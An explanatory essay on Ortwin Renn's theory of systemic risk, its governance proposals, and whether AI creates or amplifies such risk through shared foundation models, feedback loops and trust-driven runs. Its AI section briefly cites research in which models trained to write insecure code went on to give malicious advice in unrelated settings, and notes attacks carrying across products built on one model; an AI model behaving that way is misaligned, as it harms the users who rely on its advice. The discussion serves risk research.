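# Ortwin Renn's Concept of Systemic Risk and Its Application to AI

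## What Renn and his colleagues mean by systemic risk

The German sociologist Ortwin Renn uses "systemic risk" to mean a threat to the functioning of a system that society depends on, with effects that can spread beyond the system where it began. His usual examples are banking, power grids, food supply and the climate, though his recent work also mentions AI. The European Union's AI Act defines the term differently, tying it to the capabilities of general-purpose AI models. Renn has spent his career studying how societies judge and manage danger. In 2018 he was scientific director of the Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies in Potsdam and professor of environmental sociology and technology assessment at Stuttgart. His main partner on the theory, Klaus Lucas, is an emeritus professor of thermodynamics from Aachen, which explains why their articles about financial crises and migration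 also discuss lasers and chemical reactors.

### From banking to vital systems

*Things are different today* (Renn, Lucas and colleagues, 2017) traces the term "systemic risk" to debates about the world's financial system after the Bretton Woods arrangement of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the 1970s. Bank supervisors already had tools against the failure of a single bank, chiefly deposit insurance and minimum capital requirements. The newer worry was contagion, in which one bank's losses drag down others until a national or even the global financial system stops working. Rules against contagion are called "macro-prudential". One example is the Basel III capital buffer, which changes with the ratio of credit to GDP.

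The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, extended the term "systemic risk" beyond banking in *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003). The report applied it to risks that affect vital systems such as health, transport and telecommunications. It contrasted these with car accidents, which are terrible for those involved but have only an isolated effect on society. It covered natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety, but expressly excluded systemic risks to financial markets. Renn and three co-authors had written a contribution to the project in 2002. Limn's *systems at risk as risk to the system*, an essay on the idea's history, traces the report to a run of storms and blackouts, the BSE crisis, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the influence of the sociologist Ulrich Beck. After the crash of 2008, finance became the standard example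 of the wider concept.

Renn and Lucas later chaired an initiative on systemic risks at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities, which held workshops from 2017 to 2019 and led to a special issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. According to the Potsdam institute, now called RIFS, the issue's main insight is that systemic risks in different fields share key characteristics, which can guide how people assess and govern these risks.

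### Why the usual arithmetic fails

In *Systemic Risks*, Renn (2016) uses a school fire as an example of a conventional risk. The fire may destroy the building and interrupt the children's education. But the harm is limited, because sprinklers and drills will probably save everyone, insurance will pay for most of the damage, and lessons will resume within days. Rich countries have become very good at managing such risks. In Germany, for example, fatal accidents at work fell from almost 5,000 in 1960 to fewer than 500 in 2014. In *The Systemic Risk Perspective*, Renn adds that conventional risks follow linear chains of cause and effect, so a well-aimed intervention in the chain can work.

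The standard way to put a number on such a risk is the expected value. The analyst lists every possible outcome, gives each a probability *p* and a measure of harm *h*, multiplies the two and adds up the results:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

This method works well for deaths from heart attacks and strokes. The possible outcomes are the whole numbers from zero up to the size of the population, the probabilities come from past records, and the number of deaths is the measure of harm. For Germany, the sum is roughly 80,000 deaths in 1992 and roughly 50,000 ten years later. The difference is a fair measure of progress.

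The financial crisis cast doubt on both ingredients. Nobody had the data to estimate the probability of a global collapse, and nobody could list all the ways one might unfold. The measure of harm was also uncertain, because a bank's shareholders, its regulator and the taxpayer rank the same outcomes differently, and their rankings may change over time, contain gaps or contradict themselves. Renn's group acknowledges that mathematicians have since made progress in measuring financial risk. But in *Systemic Risks*, Lucas, Renn and Jaeger (2018) conclude that the conventional methods cannot be applied without a well-defined set of events and well-defined preferences. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, a recent research agenda from outside Renn's group, finds the same problem in the classic framework of Kaplan and Garrick, which assumes a bounded system,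 traceable consequences and quantifiable uncertainties. Renn's group would replace the single number with several indicators, combined into a small set of coherent scenarios.

### Five features

The 2016 article lists four features of systemic risk, and later publications add a fifth.

*Complexity and interconnection.* So many intermediate causes and feedback loops lie between an action and its effect that nobody can work out the behaviour of the whole from that of the parts. Lucas and colleagues describe, for example, a model of Italy's 380-kilovolt power network in which each component carries a load and fails above a limit. When the modellers add some load to every component, one fails and puts extra load on the rest, which pushes some of them past their own limits and starts a cascade. As the total load rises, cascades become more likely, and the blackout tends to come abruptly. Similarly,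 in stress tests of banks, a bank's position in the network of financial institutions matters at least as much as its size.

*Effects across borders and sectors.* BSE, or mad cow disease, began as a problem in British farming and then damaged the animal feed industry, the national economy, public health procedures and politics. Renn also suggests a much longer chain of effects, from the 2008 financial crisis to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Investors with few alternatives speculated in food, the prices of rice and corn rose, poor countries borrowed to feed their people, and many West African governments suspended investment in health care. He claims only that nobody can rule out the link, which is weak support for it, but the example shows why a specialist in any one of these fields would miss it.

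Renn and his colleagues describe systemic risks as having *non-linear effects with tipping points*. An effect is non-linear when it is out of proportion to its cause, and a tipping point is a threshold past which a small further change moves the system into a different state that is hard to reverse. In a crowd at ordinary densities, for example, the flow of people varies in proportion to how tightly they are packed. Past a critical density, this relation no longer holds, people lose control of their own movement, and waves of pressure run through the crowd and can kill. An organiser who had only observed crowds at safe densities would have no reason to expect this.

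*Systemic risks involve chance effects that confidence intervals cannot capture.* For a conventional risk, the interval is a range around one quantity, even if it is wide and disputed. Renn cites the general medical opinion that pesticide residues and preservatives in food account for about 26 cancer cases in every 100,000 Germans, with a confidence interval of roughly 0 to 120, while some environmental groups put the figure as high as 240. A financial system on the edge of collapse has no meaningful middle value, because it either recovers or breaks down, and minor events may decide which.

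*Late public and political attention.* Renn writes in *New challenges for risk analysis. Systemic risks* that these risks often get less attention than they deserve. His group gives several reasons. People look for causes close to their effects in time and space. They learn by trial and error, which works badly when errors have no bad consequences until the tipping point. And each contributor, such as a single emitter of carbon dioxide, adds so little to the total that restraint seems pointless. The Society for Risk Analysis (2020), in notes on systemic risk and COVID-19, adds institutional inertia and short-term legislation. Late attention differs from the other features because it describes society's response rather than the system at risk. Renn's group still counts climate change as systemic even though it now gets a great deal of attention.

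The related term "polycrisis" means several simultaneous crises that worsen one another. Liu and Renn (2025), in *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk*, find that research on systemic risk looks mainly at prevention and the conditions before a crisis, while research on polycrisis concentrates on handling crises that have already broken out. They write that systemic risk generally arises within one system, whereas a polycrisis entangles several and may include crises that happen to coincide and then interact. They also find that work on systemic risk stresses the complexity of the risks, and work on polycrisis the complexity of the systems' surroundings. The claim that systemic risk arises within one system is in tension with Renn's own insistence on effects in other sectors, so it makes most sense as a claim about where the risk starts.

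### Catastrophe at a branching point

*Things are different today* (published online in December 2017 and in print in 2019) gives a stricter definition of systemic risk than a list of features. An agent, which may be a person, a firm or a government, faces a systemic risk when it expects that some of the possible futures at a branching point of a global system would be catastrophic.

A system is at a branching point when small events can send it down very different paths. In calm periods, a few large-scale variables, such as interest rates and inflation, describe a financial system well enough, and the actions of individual traders cancel out. Slow changes from outside can erode this stability. Renn and colleagues point to three changes that together brought the financial system to a branching point before 2008: globalisation, which tightened the links between institutions and weakened national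 regulators; growing private debt; and rising inequality, which increased demand for credit. They find no comparable evidence that public debt contributed. The small event that mattered was the quick succession of dealings that ended in the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers.

"Catastrophic" also has an exact meaning here. A future is catastrophic for a given agent if no ordinary gain can make up for it. The definition rests on what economists call lexicographic preferences, which work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only among words that share the first. One person might accept a world without coral reefs in return for enough economic growth. Another would refuse any amount of growth and would compare growth rates only among worlds that still have reefs. According to the paper, the second person is neither irrational nor badly informed, but has no rate of exchange between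 reefs and money. This further undermines the expected value, because no single scale of harm can measure both kinds of loss.

A risk is therefore systemic *for somebody*. Lucas and colleagues observe that the breakdown of a dictatorship is a catastrophe for the dictator and an opportunity for others. They also don't want the world to avoid every branching point, because they expect that moving the world economy off its environmentally destructive path would mean passing through some.

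### What lasers can teach about societies

Lucas contributed the claim that physical, chemical and social systems tip in the same way. The group calls this homomorphism, a similarity in structure between things made of quite different parts.

The laser is the model case. At low power, its atoms emit a jumble of light waves, much as a lamp does. Once the energy pumped in from outside passes a threshold, one wave grows and suppresses the others, then forces the atoms that produce it to emit in step with it. Lucas calls the pumping energy a *control parameter* and the dominant wave an *order parameter*. Because the atoms change far faster than the wave, the description can leave out most of their details, and systems with very different parts can be described by similar equations.

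Lucas and colleagues apply the same account to public opinion. Citizens form public opinion together, and it influences each citizen's views in turn through the mass media. Here the order parameter is the distribution of approval, refusal and indifference on a question such as a yearly limit on refugees. The control parameters are movements of people and information across the border. A false report about migrants changes little in settled times, but it may help to divide a society that is near a threshold. In one simulation of this kind, the sociologist Nicole Saam gave simulated citizens of Thailand attitudes for or against military rule, which changed with probabilities that depended on everyone else's attitudes. The simulation produced long calm periods broken by coups, similar to the pattern in Thailand's history.

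So the same pattern carries over, in which pressure builds slowly, change comes suddenly, and the path depends on history. Fluctuations also tend to grow near a threshold, which suggests what to watch. The group lists possible warning signs, including the ratio of local uprisings to police interventions before a revolution and the amount of conflict-related news before a war.

Much else in the physics does not apply to societies. Physicists know the laws by which atoms and light interact, but people who model societies have to assume the rules and usually lack the data to estimate the numbers in them, so their results are scenarios, not predictions. People also remember, want things, talk to one another, and can notice a pattern and act to break it. The authors call the evidence for common patterns "overwhelming", but in the same essay they concede that nobody knows how much of this behaviour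 is general and how much is specific to each system. The concession seems more accurate. A simulation that produces coups shows that a simple mechanism could be enough to cause them, but not that it caused the real ones.

### A tipping point in numbers

A standard textbook model, which is not Renn's, makes the mechanism easy to check by hand:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here *x* is the state of the system, dx/dt is the speed at which it changes, and *r* is an outside pressure. Lucas calls *r* the control parameter and *x* the order parameter. The system rests where the right-hand side equals zero. With no pressure (r = 0), it has two stable states, at −1 and 1, with a dividing point between them at 0. Suppose the system starts in the lower state and the pressure rises slowly.

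| Pressure r | Lower stable state | Upper stable state | Push needed to leave the lower state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 1.13 | 0.45 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.39 | none | 1.16 | none |

The lower state meets the watershed and vanishes where the slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², is zero. This happens at x = −1/√3 (about −0.58), when the pressure is 2/(3√3) (about 0.385). No stable state remains nearby, so the system jumps to about x = 1.15.

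As the pressure rises from 0 to 0.38, *x* moves by only 0.37. The next 0.01 of pressure moves it by about 1.79. Trial and error works poorly here because someone watching only *x* would get little warning of the jump. A chance shock can also tip the system, and the last column shows that the size of shock needed falls from 1 at zero pressure to 0.11 at a pressure of 0.38.

If the pressure returns to 0.38, or even to zero, the system stays in the upper state, and it drops back only when *r* falls below about −0.385. A government that reversed only the last step it took before a collapse would therefore not undo the collapse. The model's threshold is known to three decimals, but a fishery or a banking system may have no such equation, and people often learn where the threshold was by crossing it.

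### Is the concept precise enough?

In *Hedge Funds*, a review of research on the industry, Getmansky, Lee and Lo (2015) object that the literature's definitions of systemic risk lack precision and clarity. Liu and Renn report this objection in one sentence and don't answer it. It deserves more attention, because a definition of systemic risk can determine who may intervene. After the crash, the economist John Taylor argued that the term had no clear operational definition, and he tended to distrust interventions made in its name. Christian Noyer, then governor of the French central bank, took the opposite view and called systemic risk the risk that regulation had failed to capture.

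The objection succeeds against the broad definition of systemic risk as a threat to a system that society depends on. Renn and his colleagues make this argument themselves against the OECD's version. They see no plausible way to decide how large the damage must be, how large a group counts as a society, or how far that society must depend on the system. Renn's broad wording is open to the same questions. Renn has also changed his mind about a rival definition from the economists Kaufman and Scott, who define systemic risk as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to its parts. In 2016 he judged this definition robust enough for general use, but a year later he and his co-authors rejected it because lighting a match would count as a systemic risk.

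The stricter definition is more defensible because it replaces "how large?", which has no clear answer, with the question of whether the agent would accept any ordinary gain in exchange. But it also means that two governments can look at the same facts and disagree about whether a systemic risk exists without either being wrong. More seriously, the definition depends on what the agent *expects*, so someone who has not noticed the danger does not, strictly, face a systemic risk. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that systemic risks typically receive attention late. The word "global" would also exclude the collapse of one country's power grid. The group's later work uses "transboundary" instead and allows for local or regional systemic risks.

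The 2017 paper offers a general reply, although it does not address Getmansky and her co-authors. It argues that the field needs clear and useful concepts but not a single standard definition. In its account, people learn what a systemic risk is from model cases, such as the financial crisis, climate change or the tensions that could lead to a third world war, and then judge new cases by their similarity to these. Many working concepts are like this, and the reply is good enough for telling a climate breakdown from a school fire. It gives much less help to an official who must decide whether a particular firm or product falls under a rule, because the firm's lawyers will point to differences from the model cases.

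## How Renn's group would govern systemic risks

In a 2021 interview with BfR2GO, the magazine of Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, Renn said that regulators still lack the right instruments for systemic risks. His group proposes that agencies assess risks across sectors and work together, that stakeholders and citizens help decide how to respond, and that vital systems become resilient to unforeseen shocks.

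### Why ordinary risk management falls short

Almost every country divides risks among specialised bodies, with one for natural hazards, another for chemicals and another for industrial accidents. Liu and Renn object that harm crosses these divisions. A natural disaster can wreck a plant and release toxic chemicals into the water, leaving the problem to a health agency that had no part in planning for it. Agencies also undermine one another's work by pursuing their own mandates. Strict building rules in a flood-prone area make houses safer but more expensive, so fewer people can afford them and the risk of poverty grows.

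Reducing one risk can raise another even when no rival agencies are involved. If a solar plant replaces a fossil-fuel plant, the risk to the climate falls, but blackouts may become more likely when the sun isn't shining. Storage or backup plants can fill the gap, so this isn't a reason to reject solar power. But an agency that counts only the risk in its own mandate will record only the benefit, and may never ask who pays for the backup.

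Regulators also normally learn from accidents, as when investigators find out why cars crash and the rules change. Since trial and error fails near a tipping point, governments would have to act before any damage is visible, which is hard to defend when the measure is expensive. Liu and Renn add that disputes among experts can paralyse politicians or push them towards popular but weak measures. Teaching people about climate change, for example, may win more support but achieve less than rules and prices that cut fossil fuel use.

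The criticism best fits agencies with a single narrow mandate. Bank supervisors already look partly beyond individual banks when they set capital buffers based on credit in the whole economy, so existing institutions can learn to monitor a system as well as its parts.

### Why people pay too little attention

Better agencies would still need public support, which Renn's group expects to come late. The group's explanation draws on *The social amplification of risk*, a 1988 paper that Renn co-wrote. The paper started from the opposite puzzle of why risks that experts consider minor often cause great public concern and serious economic damage. In its framework, journalists, officials, campaigners and neighbours pass on news of a danger, and each can make it seem larger ("amplification") or smaller ("attenuation"). People then act on what they have heard. For instance, they may stop buying a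 food and ruin farmers whose animals were healthy. According to *The social amplification of risk framework*, a later discussion of the idea, the process can therefore change the risk itself as well as people's opinion of it.

In *Social perception of systemic risks* (2022), Schweizer, Goble and Renn apply the framework to serious dangers that people play down, and argue that it needs extending for this purpose. Renn's own institute, the Research Institute for Sustainability, gives several further reasons for neglect in its summary of their study, *Why Systemic Risks Are Often Underestimated* (2021). People rely on cultural memories of the dangers that earlier generations faced. Scientists can offer only uncertain models, which many people see as unfinished and no basis for action, even when the analysis is sound. Most people can't check the science themselves, and they get frustrated when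 findings change or conflict. Digital media then sort them into camps that hear mainly their own side.

Fatalism also discourages action on climate change, because some people think it is too late. Others trust that the climate targets will be met later through geoengineering, which nobody can yet use on a large scale.

In the BfR2GO interview, Renn said that people partly undervalue systemic risks because the effects fall outside the field where the trouble began. The loss of a few species, for example, seems unimportant to someone who leaves out the indirect effects. But he added that people judge a risk less by whether it is systemic than by traits such as whether they chose it and how dreadful the consequences seem. A systemic risk that people did not choose and that seems dreadful could therefore cause plenty of alarm. His framework allows for either neglect or alarm and does not by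 itself predict which will occur. Most of the group's evidence for neglect comes from climate change and may not apply to every systemic risk.

To keep people from neglecting systemic risks, Schweizer and colleagues recommend graphic simulations of how such a risk develops and what different countermeasures would do. The institute's summary adds games and easily understood stories. These tools partly make up for the failure of trial and error with systemic risks, because players can cross a simulated tipping point, see what follows and start again.

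### Assessment across sectors

Liu and Renn would have a joint team trace how each measure affects other risks before anyone adopts it. For the solar plant, that means assessing the climate benefit and the danger of blackouts together, then looking for the best realistic compromise. In the Research Institute for Sustainability's *Polycrisis and Systemic Risks* (2025), Renn recommends that modellers focus mainly on the interactions between risks, instead of studying each risk alone and adding up the results.

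The agencies would have to cooperate, which Liu and Renn concede is difficult. They want institutions that encourage cooperation at every level, from departments within a company to ministries and United Nations programmes. In *Governance of Systemic Risks for Disaster Prevention and Mitigation*, a paper for the UN's 2019 report on disaster risk, Schweizer and Renn suggest two practical aids: a shared database that connects local, national and global information on hazards, and an independent institution that looks for early signs of systemic risks.

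It is less clear where such an assessment should stop, since almost everything affects everything else a little. Liu and Renn list the choice of a system's boundaries among the unanswered questions. They advise analysts to identify the agents most able to cause harm and concentrate on how these interact. That makes the work manageable, but identifying those agents already requires much of the assessment. In practice, a team would need to start with a rough guess about which agents these are and revise it.

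### Resilience and stress tests

No assessment will find every danger, so the group also wants systems that can cope with surprises. Liu and Renn distinguish three types of resilience. A power company on a stormy coast (not their example) illustrates the differences between the three.

*Bounce-back resilience* means returning to the original state as fast as possible. For example, after a storm, the company's crews put the same lines back on new poles within two days. The customers are happy, but an equally strong storm will bring the lines down again.

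With *adaptive resilience*, the people who run the system learn from the shock. The company studies which lines fell, buries the most exposed ones and changes its repair plans, so that a similar storm cuts off fewer homes.

*Transformative resilience* means redesigning the system because the old design no longer works. The company might replace its single long supply line with local generators, batteries and small networks that can run on their own. This costs the most and brings new weaknesses, such as dependence on the batteries and the software that controls them.

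Liu and Renn also describe a fourth approach, modelled on evolution. Engineers would make many randomly altered digital copies of a system, expose them all to simulated shocks, and use the copy that survives best as a blueprint. Nobody has to guess the right design in advance, but someone has to choose the shocks, and the resulting design has been tested only against those.

Schweizer and Renn accept that resilience may make a system less efficient or increase smaller risks. In their example, frequent small wildfires cost foresters money, but a forest that has gone many years without a fire can burn catastrophically.

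A stress test shows where resilience is missing. The tester subjects a system, often in a simulation, to extreme but plausible conditions and observes what fails. Since the financial crisis, regulators have often used such tests to check whether banks hold enough capital. Liu and Renn would include "black swans", events that seem very unlikely but would do tremendous damage. Each one is improbable, but there are so many candidates that one of them is quite likely to happen. Suppose a system faces 200 independent shocks, each with a chance of 1 in 500 per year. The chance of at least one in a given year is

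1 − (499/500)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33,

and over ten years it is about 0.98. (If the shocks tend to arrive together, the chance of at least one is lower, but the chance of several at once is higher.)

The real shock will probably not be among those tested. According to Liu and Renn, managers can still be fairly confident that a system will survive it if the system has survived a wide variety of test shocks. This holds only if the tests strain the system in the same ways as the real shock. A hospital could pass tests for floods, fires and power cuts, all of which leave its staff healthy, and then fail in an epidemic that makes half of them too ill to work.

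A *reverse stress test* reduces this problem by starting with a known weakness and asking what could exploit it. Schweizer and Renn argue that a stress test of the Fukushima nuclear plant before the 2011 disaster, using conditions worse than its design allowed for, could have revealed that an emergency generator stood too close to the sea defences. This weakness is easy to identify in hindsight, but the tester would only have needed to ask what would happen if seawater reached the generator, without predicting the earthquake.

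### How a deliberation would work

Assessments and stress tests can show what might happen, but not how much people should give up for safety. The group turns to "inclusive risk governance" for that decision, in which experts, stakeholders and the public all take part. Schweizer (2021), in the *Journal of Risk Research*, takes a four-stage framework from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a body that advises on how to handle risk, and applies it to systemic risks. Schweizer and Renn use the same framework.

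1. In *pre-assessment*, government, scientists, industry and civil society set out how each of them sees the problem.
2. In *appraisal*, scientists estimate the hazard and who is vulnerable to it, while social researchers use surveys and focus groups to find out what worries people.
3. In *characterisation and evaluation*, the participants judge whether the risk is acceptable as it is, tolerable with more protection, or intolerable, in which case the activity must stop or give way to a substitute.
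4. In *management*, the people in charge compare the options, choose one and monitor the results, which may send everyone back to an earlier stage.

Who needs to take part in the discussion depends on what is in doubt. If experts disagree about causes, they and the agency's staff can try to resolve the disagreement. If the best experts cannot resolve it, more discussion among them won't help much, and the aim shifts to resilience. If people draw different conclusions from the same findings, or hold different values, the discussion has to include civil society.

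Liu and Renn adopt a two-step procedure from the US National Research Council for bringing in expert evidence. First, experts from several fields jointly estimate the probable effects of each option. Representatives of stakeholders and the public then deliberate about which effects they want. For a power station in an earthquake zone, engineers might estimate how much a stronger building would reduce the risk and what it would cost. The second group would consider how much the operator is willing to pay and how much risk the neighbours will accept. Residents can also contribute facts, since local knowledge sometimes goes back centuries, much further than the scientific records.

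Liu and Renn suggest round tables for organised groups, such as companies and charities. For everyone else, they suggest citizens' assemblies, whose members are drawn by lot. How much power these bodies should have is a separate choice. IRGC's *Stakeholder Involvement*, guidance written with Renn's institute, describes a range from informing people to consulting them to "co-determination", where they share in the decision. Liu and Renn favour shared decisions, though they admit authorities may be hard to convince.

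### Objections and evidence

Deliberation can take longer than a crisis such as a bank run, which may be over in a weekend. The group addresses this partly by using deliberation selectively. Schweizer and Renn see little need for a long debate about compulsory seat belts, because the benefit is uncontroversial. The US National Academies' *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, a chapter of the report behind the two-step procedure, acknowledges that more discussion can conflict with the need to reach a decision, and leaves the responsible officials to judge what suits the case. This is sensible for slow problems such as climate change. For fast ones, the deliberation would have to come before the crisis. For example, citizens could decide in advance which users should lose power first in a shortage, and leave the operators to carry that out.

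Participants may still disagree about values at the end. Schweizer and Renn hope for consensus "or at least consent on dissent", meaning that people accept that they differ and can live with the outcome. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* likewise holds that deliberation "does not assume consensus". A deeper difficulty is that Liu and Renn ask participants to find reasonable trade-offs, while Renn's stricter definition of systemic risk rests on people who refuse some trades altogether, such as giving up coral reefs for economic growth. They don't discuss this conflict. A fair procedure may persuade such people to accept defeat, but they would not regard such trades as compromises.

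The group offers the least guidance on responsibility. Schweizer and Renn want everyone at the centre of the process to know their duties, and Liu and Renn say that balancing values requires political legitimacy, but neither paper settles who must answer for a jointly agreed plan that fails. A law could require one named authority to decide and to explain publicly whenever it departs from the citizens' advice. That would make responsibility clear but turn co-determination back into consultation.

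In *Meeting of Minds*, Goldschmidt and Renn (2006) evaluated a European citizens' deliberation on brain science. It brought together 126 lay people, chosen at random but with a mix of ages, sexes and levels of education. Observers attended two citizens' conventions, in June 2005 and January 2006, and filled in a structured record for every 15 minutes of discussion. The team conducted 27 interviews, mostly with organisers, facilitators and stakeholders, and judged the process by its fairness, competence, transparency and efficiency.

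Many of those interviewed praised the short brochure that prepared the citizens. But the evaluators found that scientific experts had dominated the preparation, that social and ethical views were clearly underrepresented, and that this influenced the citizens' first discussions. Stakeholders other than technical experts had no part in framing the topic. The two-step procedure could have the same problem, because experts who go first can shape what the public later sees as the question. The IRGC framework is designed to prevent this by including several groups in pre-assessment.

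The evaluation was external, though one of its authors was a leading advocate of such processes. It had no comparison group, and although the team looked at similar European projects, it could not compare them systematically because none had been externally evaluated. The criteria also concern the quality of the discussion, so a high score would not show that deliberation reduces any risk, systemic or otherwise. Liu and Renn write that the implications of their field "largely remain in the realm of hypotheses" and call for pilot programmes and comparisons between different systems of government. Until those exist, the case for deliberating about systemic risks rests on argument and on experience with other topics.

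## Whether AI is a source and amplifier of systemic risk

Renn has written about AI mostly as a tool for finding risks and only briefly as a cause of them. Other authors, using similar ideas about feedback and cascades, argue that AI could create systemic risks or make them worse. Their evidence that AI amplifies existing weaknesses is stronger than their evidence that it is a new source of systemic risk.

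### Renn's own statements on AI

Schweizer and Renn wrote a short chapter on AI for *Verantwortungsvoller Einsatz von KI?*, a German volume by Ammon, Dössel and colleagues (2021) on using AI responsibly. They ask how AI could help to find emerging risks that nobody yet fully understands, such as those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. Insurers' statistics handle such risks badly, because the losses are rare and can be enormous. But these risks often produce weak signals before they do much harm, and a computer can search large amounts of data for them.

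But few past cases exist for a program to learn from, and nobody can specify exactly what it should look for. Many of the patterns it finds unaided will be coincidences. Schweizer and Renn conclude that people must set the criteria for telling a signal from noise. They add that only human intelligence had so far succeeded at "abduction", the philosopher C. S. Peirce's term for inventing a hypothesis to explain a surprising fact. They also want people to keep making the moral judgements about how to respond to a risk, in discussion with stakeholders and the public.

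The two authors pay little attention to dangers from AI itself. They warn that training could create and amplify path dependencies if human intelligence doesn't correct it. Renn also belonged to the working group behind the volume, and the group's joint recommendations go a little further. The group fears that people will accept an AI system's output without thinking, so that errors and unfair discrimination go unnoticed. It wants lawmakers to regulate, sector by sector, any system whose results people can't follow. These are real dangers, but the group does not explain how harm from one system would spread to another.

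Renn's 2021 article with Grischa Beier and Schweizer in the journal *GAIA* concerns digital technology in general. *The Opportunities and Risks of Digitalisation for Sustainable Development*, a summary from Renn's institute, IASS, says that Renn and his co-authors favour a precautionary approach involving developers, users and regulators. RIFS reports that they also expect people to stop accepting digital innovations if the problems go unaddressed, and that they want stakeholders to help write the rules. According to RIFS, they observe in a related paper that anonymity on social media protects people who speak out but also encourages abuse. This work extends Renn's ideas about inclusive governance to a new field, but it adds little about AI.

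Liu and Renn come closest to calling AI a source of systemic risk. They group it with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as technological systems whose disruption could cascade into fields from national security to personal privacy, but they don't explain how a disruption of AI would begin or spread. Elsewhere in the review, they praise AI as a tool for modelling systemic risks because it can combine social, economic and environmental data and update its predictions as new data arrive.

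About seven weeks after the journal accepted that review, Renn (2025) gave an overview of systemic risks in the public lecture *Gefühlte Angst oder echte Bedrohung?*. He listed climate change, the loss of species, corruption, imperial power politics, political extremism and several others, but not AI. A lecture slide is not a complete list, so the omission proves little. Still, Renn does not argue at length in any of these works that AI is a source of systemic risk.

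### Which of these claims still hold

AI progress has made the claim about abduction outdated. In October 2026, security researchers reported two critical flaws in the programming language PHP after audits with OpenAI and Google models (*PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, The Next Web, October 2026). To find an unknown flaw, an auditor usually has to guess how a program could fail in a way its authors overlooked, and then test the guess, which is close to what Peirce meant by abduction. Software is a favourable case, though, because a tester can often check a guess within minutes by running the code, whereas nobody can rerun a pandemic to check one. How well AI would recognise a new risk to a whole society is still unknown.

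The claim that people must supply the criteria mixes a claim about ability with one about values. The same audits weaken the claim that a program can't separate signal from noise without human rules. But no gain in capability can refute the claim that people should decide which harms are worth looking for. A better model may predict lost jobs and lost species more accurately, but a society still has to choose how much it cares about each and make a moral judgement about how to respond. Liu and Renn tie the balancing of values to political legitimacy, which a model doesn't acquire by making good predictions.

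A shortage of data also remains a problem. Liu and Renn write that machine learning is most reliable when a system is fairly stable, but early warning of a systemic risk matters most when the system is about to lose its stability. In the textbook equation dx/dt = r + x − x³, for example, x is the state of a system and r is the pressure on it. A straight line fitted to the lower stable state at r = 0, 0.20 and 0.30 predicts a state of about −0.7 at r = 0.39, but by then the system has jumped to about 1.2.

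A more flexible program might detect that the points curve upwards, but it could not predict from them where the system will end up unless the equation was already built into it. As a partial remedy, Liu and Renn propose building known physical laws into a model, so that its structure stays valid even under new conditions, such as a warmer climate. This helps much less with financial markets or public opinion, where modellers have to assume the rules.

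### Many users of one model

AI could create a systemic risk because so many organisations depend on the same few models. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI systems and their surroundings behave like other complex systems, such as power grids and financial markets. Developers build many products on a small number of "foundation models", which are expensive to train and cheap to adapt. A minor defect in one of these models can therefore appear in every product built on it. An attack that works against one of those products may also work against the others.

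Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to finance in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors the stability of the financial system. They argue that banks that rely on the same model will tend to hold similar investments and react to news in the same way. When bad news arrives, these banks all sell, and prices fall. Banks and investors with large debts must then sell even more to pay them down.

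Suppose, for illustration, that ten banks each use a risk model that has a 5% chance of a serious error in a given year. If the models err independently, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the banks share one model, the chance is 1 in 20. A single bank can't easily see this difference, because its own model has a 5% chance of error either way. A supervisor who looked only at the expected number of failures would also miss it, because that number is 0.5 in both cases.

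Such dependence is older than AI. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that risk managers everywhere learn the same financial theory from the same textbooks, and that four suppliers hold more than half the market for financial risk software. Their most vivid example of relying on one supplier is the faulty CrowdStrike security update that disabled millions of Windows computers in July 2024 (they misdate it to 2025). The cause was an ordinary software fault, so the case is evidence that dependence on one supplier can cause widespread failure, but not evidence about AI in particular.

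Neither Kolt and colleagues nor Cecchetti and colleagues have observed a shared AI model causing a market or an infrastructure to fail. Kolt's group reasons mainly from complexity theory and analogies, though it also cites experiments. In one line of research, models that wrote insecure code also tended to misbehave in unrelated settings, for example by giving malicious advice, which suggests that a defect in a shared model may affect more than one use. Cecchetti's group calls its own list of AI's relevant features "speculative and ultimately incomplete". It cites a spring 2023 survey of 85 EU banks, most of which were neither using AI nor planning to do so soon, but adds that the field has since moved too fast for the survey to be a good guide. By 2024, half of the insurers that answered an EU survey were using AI in non-life insurance.

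### Feedback, trust and sudden runs

A shared model can do more damage if its output changes the data it later learns from. Kolt and colleagues give the example of programs that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers take the prediction into account, the sale price moves towards it, and the program learns from the sale, so an early error can become self-confirming.

AI models can also learn from text that other models wrote, which can cause errors to build up from one generation to the next. Experiments have produced this effect in some circumstances. But Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data were also central to training newer reasoning models, so learning from model output is not always harmful. Whether it does harm depends largely on whether people or programs filter out bad material before training.

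Loops could also run through physical infrastructure. Kolt and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres on which AI runs, so one malfunction could affect both. Cecchetti and colleagues imagine AI failing in a power or telecom network, which paralyses digital payments and leads to a financial crisis. Both would be the kind of cross-sector cascade that interests Renn, but they remain thought experiments.

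Changes in trust are a more specific way that a sudden collapse could happen. The research that Cecchetti and colleagues review suggests that people are slow to trust algorithms, then tend to trust them blindly, and quickly abandon them after a visible error. In a study by Klingbeil and colleagues, people followed advice they knew came from AI even when it conflicted with other information and with their own interests.

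Reliance on a single AI tool could lead to a financial run. Suppose many investors take positions that the tool recommends, and it does well for several years. They stop checking it and take larger risks. Then someone discovers a serious flaw in the tool, and the investors all try to exit their positions within hours. A fund that promised to repay its investors on demand, but holds assets it can't sell quickly, runs out of cash. The danger is hard to see during the years of good results, as it is before a tipping point.

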